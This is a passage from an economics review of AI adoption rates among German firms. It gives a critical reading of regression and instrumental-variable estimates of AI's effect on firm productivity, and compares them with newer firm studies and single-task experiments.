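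The 39 per cent is an unweighted share of the sample, so it probably overstates adoption among German firms as a whole. It is also not directly comparable with the 12 per cent for 2023, and adoption probably rose by less between the two surveys than the difference between those figures.

Other estimates of AI adoption among German firms range from 14.8 to 36 per cent. KfW (2026), Germany's state-owned development bank, put adoption among small and medium-sized firms at 20 per cent for 2022 to 2024, weighted by the number of firms. LISER's *AI adoption by firms in Luxembourg* (2026), which identified users from the text of company websites, gave 14.8 per cent for Germany. The industry association Bitkom reported 36 per cent in *Durchbruch bei Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025) ("Breakthrough in artificial intelligence"), up from 20 per cent a year earlier. Bitkom's figure is close to the 39 per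 cent figure, but this may be a coincidence because the sources differ in the firms they cover, their dates and their definitions of use.

Firms can adopt AI without using it heavily. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a euro-area study in which adoption exceeded 80 per cent in the Netherlands, Finland and Austria, but only 7 per cent of all firms in the study called their use significant.

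### Why the correlations do not show what causes adoption

The regressions in the review identify the kinds of firm that use AI, which helps predict where it will spread. They do not show that a firm would adopt AI if it grew, hired graduates or started doing R&D. For example, large firms can more easily afford AI, but AI may also help firms grow. Measuring size in the previous period does not fully solve this problem, because a firm that used AI in 2023 may have started in 2016 and grown since.

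R&D raises a similar problem because firms that develop their own AI may record the work as R&D, which would automatically produce a correlation. That cannot be the whole explanation, since continuous R&D was also associated with a 5.6 percentage point higher probability of using AI developed mainly by others. R&D staff may make it easier for a firm to judge and install such products. But a manager who likes new technology might also fund both R&D and AI, in which case a subsidy that raised R&D would not change AI adoption.

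## Estimates of AI's effect on firm productivity

In their 2023 productivity paper, Czarnitzki and colleagues tried to separate the contribution of AI from existing differences between firms that use it and firms that do not. They used 2018 data on 5,851 German firms, of which 409 used AI. AI users had average sales of €114 million and 245 employees, compared with €34 million and 84 employees for non-users. Average sales divided by average employment were only 18 per cent higher for AI users, and some of that gap may come from better machinery or larger purchases of materials.

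### AI as an input to production

Economists allow for several inputs at once with a production function, an equation that relates a firm's output to what it puts in. The 2023 paper uses the common Cobb-Douglas form, which multiplies the inputs together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum that a regression can estimate:

ln Y = ln A + α ln K + β ln L + γ ln M + δ AI

Y is annual sales, K the value of tangible assets such as machinery, L the number of full-time employees, and M spending on materials, energy and purchased services. A is total factor productivity, meaning whatever makes one firm sell more than another with the same inputs. In theory AI is another input, an intangible asset that firms accumulate much like software, but the main AI variable is simply 1 for firms that use AI and 0 for those that don't. The coefficient δ is therefore the difference in log sales between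 users and non-users with the same labour, capital and materials.

The other coefficients look sensible. Having 10 per cent more employees is associated with about 5.7 per cent higher sales, and the coefficients on the three inputs add up to about 1, so a firm that doubled all three would roughly double its sales. However, sales in euros are an imperfect measure of output, because a firm that uses AI to charge higher prices will look more productive even if it produces no more.

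### Estimates from 1 to 242 per cent

The simplest regression contains only the inputs and AI use, and gives an AI coefficient of 0.139. When Czarnitzki and colleagues added controls for age, industry, continuous R&D, newly acquired technology and past software spending, the coefficient fell to between 0.055 and 0.057, depending on how they measured software spending. The controls therefore account for about 60 per cent of the original estimate. The smaller estimates are statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. Czarnitzki and colleagues acknowledge that some of the software spending may itself have paid for AI, in which case the controls remove part of AI's effect.

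The researchers used instrumental variables (IVs) for AI use to deal with differences that the controls miss. They also combined these with entropy balancing, which weights the non-users so that as a group they resemble the AI users. Suppose AI users have 260 employees on average, while the non-users are 80 firms with 20 employees and 20 firms with 500, for an average of 116. Counting each large non-user four times as much as each small one raises the non-users' average to 260. The actual procedure matches the mean, standard deviation and skewness of every control variable at once, while keeping the weights as even as possible.

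Unlike matching in pairs, entropy balancing uses all the non-users, but it too can adjust only for characteristics that the survey measured. It therefore does not correct for unobserved differences between firms, although the paper presents it as a remedy for them.

First differencing removes unobserved differences between firms if they are constant over time. The regression relates growth in sales between 2017 and 2018, rather than the level of sales, to growth in employees, capital and materials. The researchers had AI data from only one survey, so they could not calculate a change in AI use. They assumed that firms using AI in 2018 had recently invested in it.

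| Method | Coefficient on AI | Standard error | Equivalent difference in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression without controls | 0.139 | 0.029 | 15% |
| Regression with controls | 0.055 to 0.057 | 0.029 | 6% |
| IV with controls | 1.179 to 1.231 | 0.290 to 0.292 | 225% to 242% |
| IV with entropy balancing | 0.299 to 0.332 | 0.156 to 0.160 | 35% to 39% |
| First differences | 0.012 | 0.007 | 1.2% in one year |
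| First differences, IV | 0.062 | 0.030 | 6.4% in one year |
| First differences, IV with entropy balancing | 0.044 | 0.020 | 4.5% in one year |

The percentages come from raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the coefficient and subtracting 1. A coefficient of 0.139 gives about 15 per cent, close to the coefficient itself, but 1.231 gives 242 per cent. Taken literally, the larger estimate means that a firm with sales of €10 million would sell €34 million after adopting AI, with no additional staff, equipment or materials. Even the bottom of the 95 per cent confidence interval is a 93 per cent increase, so imprecision alone does not explain the size of the estimate.

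Czarnitzki and colleagues distrust these estimates too, and write that such high coefficients "do not seem intuitive". They used instruments partly because they worried that productive firms are more likely to adopt AI, which would make the ordinary regression overstate the effect. Correcting for that should lower the estimate, but it rose about twentyfold. An IV estimate can validly exceed an ordinary one, for example if the firms whose adoption depends on the instruments benefit more than others, but it is hard to believe that they benefit this much.

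Entropy balancing reduced the IV estimate to about 0.3. One reason is that an IV estimate divides the instruments' link with sales by their link with AI use, and the link with AI use is about two and a half times as strong in the balanced data. That alone would reduce a coefficient of 1.2 to about 0.5. The result is still very imprecise, and the larger of the two balanced estimates is compatible with anything from 2 to 91 per cent higher sales. The paper omits the balanced regressions without instruments for brevity, although they would have shown how much balancing alone changes the 6 per cent estimate.

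The first-difference estimates are more believable in size, but they do not solve the selection problem, because AI users may have been growing faster for other reasons. These regressions also do not control for industry. About 17 per cent of the AI users were in telecommunications, programming and information services, compared with 4 per cent of the non-users, so a good year for that industry could look like an effect of AI.

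Two variations on the main estimates give weaker support to the paper's conclusion that AI significantly increases both sales and value added (sales minus purchased inputs). In one, which uses controls but no instruments, the AI coefficient for value added was 0.053 with a standard error of 0.038, which is not statistically significant.

The other variation measures how intensively a firm used AI instead of whether it used AI at all. Intensity is the share of the 20 possible combinations of AI method and business area that a firm reported. The average AI user reported about 2.5 combinations. In the regression with controls, a firm with that average intensity sold about 3.6 per cent more than a non-user, a difference again significant only at the 10 per cent level. The estimated difference rose to about 208 per cent with instruments. In first differences without instruments, the link between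 AI intensity and sales was not significant.

### Problems with the three instruments

The largest estimates, and the more significant of the first-difference ones, depend on three instruments. One is a firm's average innovation spending per employee from 2011 to 2017. Firms spend money on innovation to raise sales or cut costs, so this spending could easily affect productivity without any AI. Czarnitzki and colleagues reply that they control for continuous R&D and newly acquired technology. But both controls are yes-or-no variables, so they cannot distinguish a firm that spends €1,000 per employee from one that spends €50,000. Innovation spending also includes training, marketing and design, which neither control measures.

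Even a small direct effect on sales would substantially bias the estimate. An extra €10,000 per employee per year raised the probability of AI use by 3.3 percentage points. If the same money directly raised sales by 1 per cent, an estimate based on this instrument alone would be too high by 0.01 ÷ 0.033, or about 0.30. That error is five times the coefficient from the ordinary regression with controls.

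The second instrument is whether internal resistance had stopped or delayed innovation at the firm. The researchers expected resistance to deter AI adoption, but firms that reported it were 3.5 percentage points more likely to use AI. They nonetheless write that the instruments have the expected sign. As in the later circular-economy study, the variable may partly measure how innovative a firm is. The researchers argue that resistance can affect productivity only through R&D or technology adoption, which they control for, but their argument is about resistance as an obstacle to innovation, not as a sign of innovativeness.

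The third instrument is the number of firms in the same narrow industry that had introduced AI in earlier years. This is the most plausible of the three, because a single firm has little influence on its industry. The regression also controls for 17 broad industry groups, so it does not simply compare software companies with food manufacturers. But within a group, the industries with many adopters may have had better technology or faster-growing demand. Rivals that use AI could also reduce a firm's sales directly by taking its customers.

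The paper uses more instruments than it needs, which allows an overidentification test, Hansen's J test. Each instrument alone gives an estimate of AI's effect, and the test checks whether these estimates differ by more than chance would explain. In the main regressions they did not (p = 0.605 and 0.563), which the paper presents as support for the instruments. The test cannot detect an error that all the instruments share. If past spending, reported resistance and industry adoption all partly reflect how innovative a firm is, the estimates could be similar but much too high.

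The test did reject the instruments in a version without controls (p = 0.027). The case for the instruments assumes that the regression controls for R&D and technology, which makes this result less damaging, but their validity then depends on those controls being good enough.

Czarnitzki and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Their data come from one country, and the panel covers only two years. They could not use the standard modern methods for estimating production functions, which account for firms choosing their labour, capital and materials with their own productivity in mind. They also had too few AI users to examine whether gains grow with experience. They recommend collecting data on AI use over a longer period and studying sudden changes, such as new regulation or technical advances.

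The paper's wording became only partly more cautious between versions. In the abstract of the 2022 discussion paper, Czarnitzki and colleagues reported "positive and significant effects" of AI on productivity. The published abstract uses the word "associations", which fits the evidence better, but the conclusion still refers to a significant "impact". Their 2025 review returns to the stronger claim, citing the paper as demonstrating that AI adoption boosts sales and value added.

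### Newer studies of firms

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, used a much larger sample of more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. It estimated that AI raises labour productivity, or output per worker, by 4 per cent. Employment did not fall, wages were higher, and the productivity gains were concentrated in medium and large firms.

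Their instrument for a European firm's AI adoption was the share of similar American firms that had adopted AI. These American firms were in the same sector, of the same size, and similar in innovation, investment, management practices and external finance. A European firm cannot influence what its American counterparts do. But two European firms in the same sector receive different values of the instrument because they differ in size, innovation or management, and those differences can affect productivity directly. The sample also contained only about 800 American firms, and the survey asked about big data analytics and AI together, so some of the "adopters" may not have used AI.

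The 4 per cent and the 6 per cent from the German regression with controls measure different things, although they are similar in size. Suppose a firm sells €10 million a year and buys €4.5 million of materials. If AI lets it sell 4 per cent more with the same staff, machinery and materials, its productivity for given inputs and its sales per employee both rise by 4 per cent. Value added per employee rises by 7 per cent, because the extra €400,000 is added to an initial value added of €5.5 million. If the firm instead sells more by installing more machinery, sales per employee still rise by 4 per cent, but productivity for given inputs may not change.

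Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain they found to capital deepening, meaning more capital per worker. Much of this gain might disappear in a production function that holds capital constant, as the German one does. Their result supports the view that AI adoption makes workers more productive, but it does not confirm the size of the German estimate.

The Irish evidence is better suited to showing what happens after adoption. Siedschlag and Duran (2025) followed firms from 2013 to 2024 and, for each year after adoption, compared changes in productivity at adopters with changes at similar non-adopters. On average the gains were small, delayed and short-lived. They were larger and lasted longer when firms used AI for marketing, business administration or ICT security, or adopted software that automates routine office work. The German first differences cover only a single year of growth,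 so they could easily miss a delayed gain or make a temporary one look lasting.

An average can also hide differences between firms that develop AI and firms that buy it. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, reviewed 44 studies of AI in firms and found only six that compared these groups. In one of the six, Calvino and Fontanelli found that the productivity gains of French firms that developed AI remained after controls for selection, while those of buyers did not. The German survey had asked who developed the AI, but the 2023 paper combines developers and buyers. Since most German users relied on AI developed mainly by others, its estimate may poorly reflect the effect on the firms that gained most.

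Simpler measures also give mixed results. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that large American companies that had adopted more AI did not consistently have higher revenue per employee. It suggests that, outside the technology sector, firms with less productive workers may find AI more attractive. Such selection would make AI look less useful than it is, whereas the usual concern is that selection exaggerates its benefits.

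In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69 per cent of the firms used AI, 89 per cent of executives reported no effect from AI on sales per employee over the previous three years. Executives expected an average gain of 1.4 per cent over the next three. However, they cannot observe how sales would have developed without AI, and many could overlook a gain of a few per cent.

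### Experiments on single tasks

Gains are much larger in experiments on individual tasks. In their 2025 review, Czarnitzki and colleagues describe a trial by Peng and colleagues in which software developers with GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, finished tasks 56 per cent faster than a control group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI assistance made customer-support agents 15 per cent more productive. Lower-skilled workers accounted for a large share of the gains in such studies. When researchers assign the tool at random, they avoid the selection problem, so these results are more credible as causal effects than any of the firm-level estimates.

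Experimental results for single tasks are hard to translate into productivity for a whole firm, according to the review. Suppose a tool halves the time that programming takes, programming fills a third of a developer's day, and developers are a tenth of the staff. The firm saves about 1.7 per cent of its total working time, and gains only if employees use the saved time well. It also has to pay for the tool and check its output. A tool can therefore greatly speed up one task but have little effect on the firm's productivity. The experiments also tested generative AI, whereas the German productivity data are from 2018, before such tools were widely used.

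### Policy advice

Czarnitzki and colleagues concluded from their 2023 results that encouraging more firms to adopt AI could bring substantial productivity gains. They advised governments to address the shortage of specialised skills, poor IT infrastructure such as limited access to secure cloud computing, and privacy rules that restrict the use of data. They also wanted managers to become more aware of what AI can do, since few firms were using it.

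This advice assumes that firms without AI would gain as much as those that already have it. Some may not have adopted AI because it offers them little, in which case a policy that persuades them to adopt it would achieve less than the estimates suggest. The barriers the paper lists come from other research, and it did not test them. Czarnitzki's later work with Carioli and Fernández linked unfilled vacancies to more AI adoption, which complicates the point about skills, although a lack of AI specialists in particular may still hold firms back.

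Czarnitzki and colleagues warned that AI might displace workers and affect low-skilled jobs more than high-skilled ones, and that governments might need to respond through education or taxation. Their estimates cannot show how large this problem is, because a firm becomes more productive whether it makes the same amount with fewer people or sells more with the same number. They called for research that separates the two. The European study by Aldasoro and colleagues found no loss of employment in the short run, while the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7 per cent over three years.
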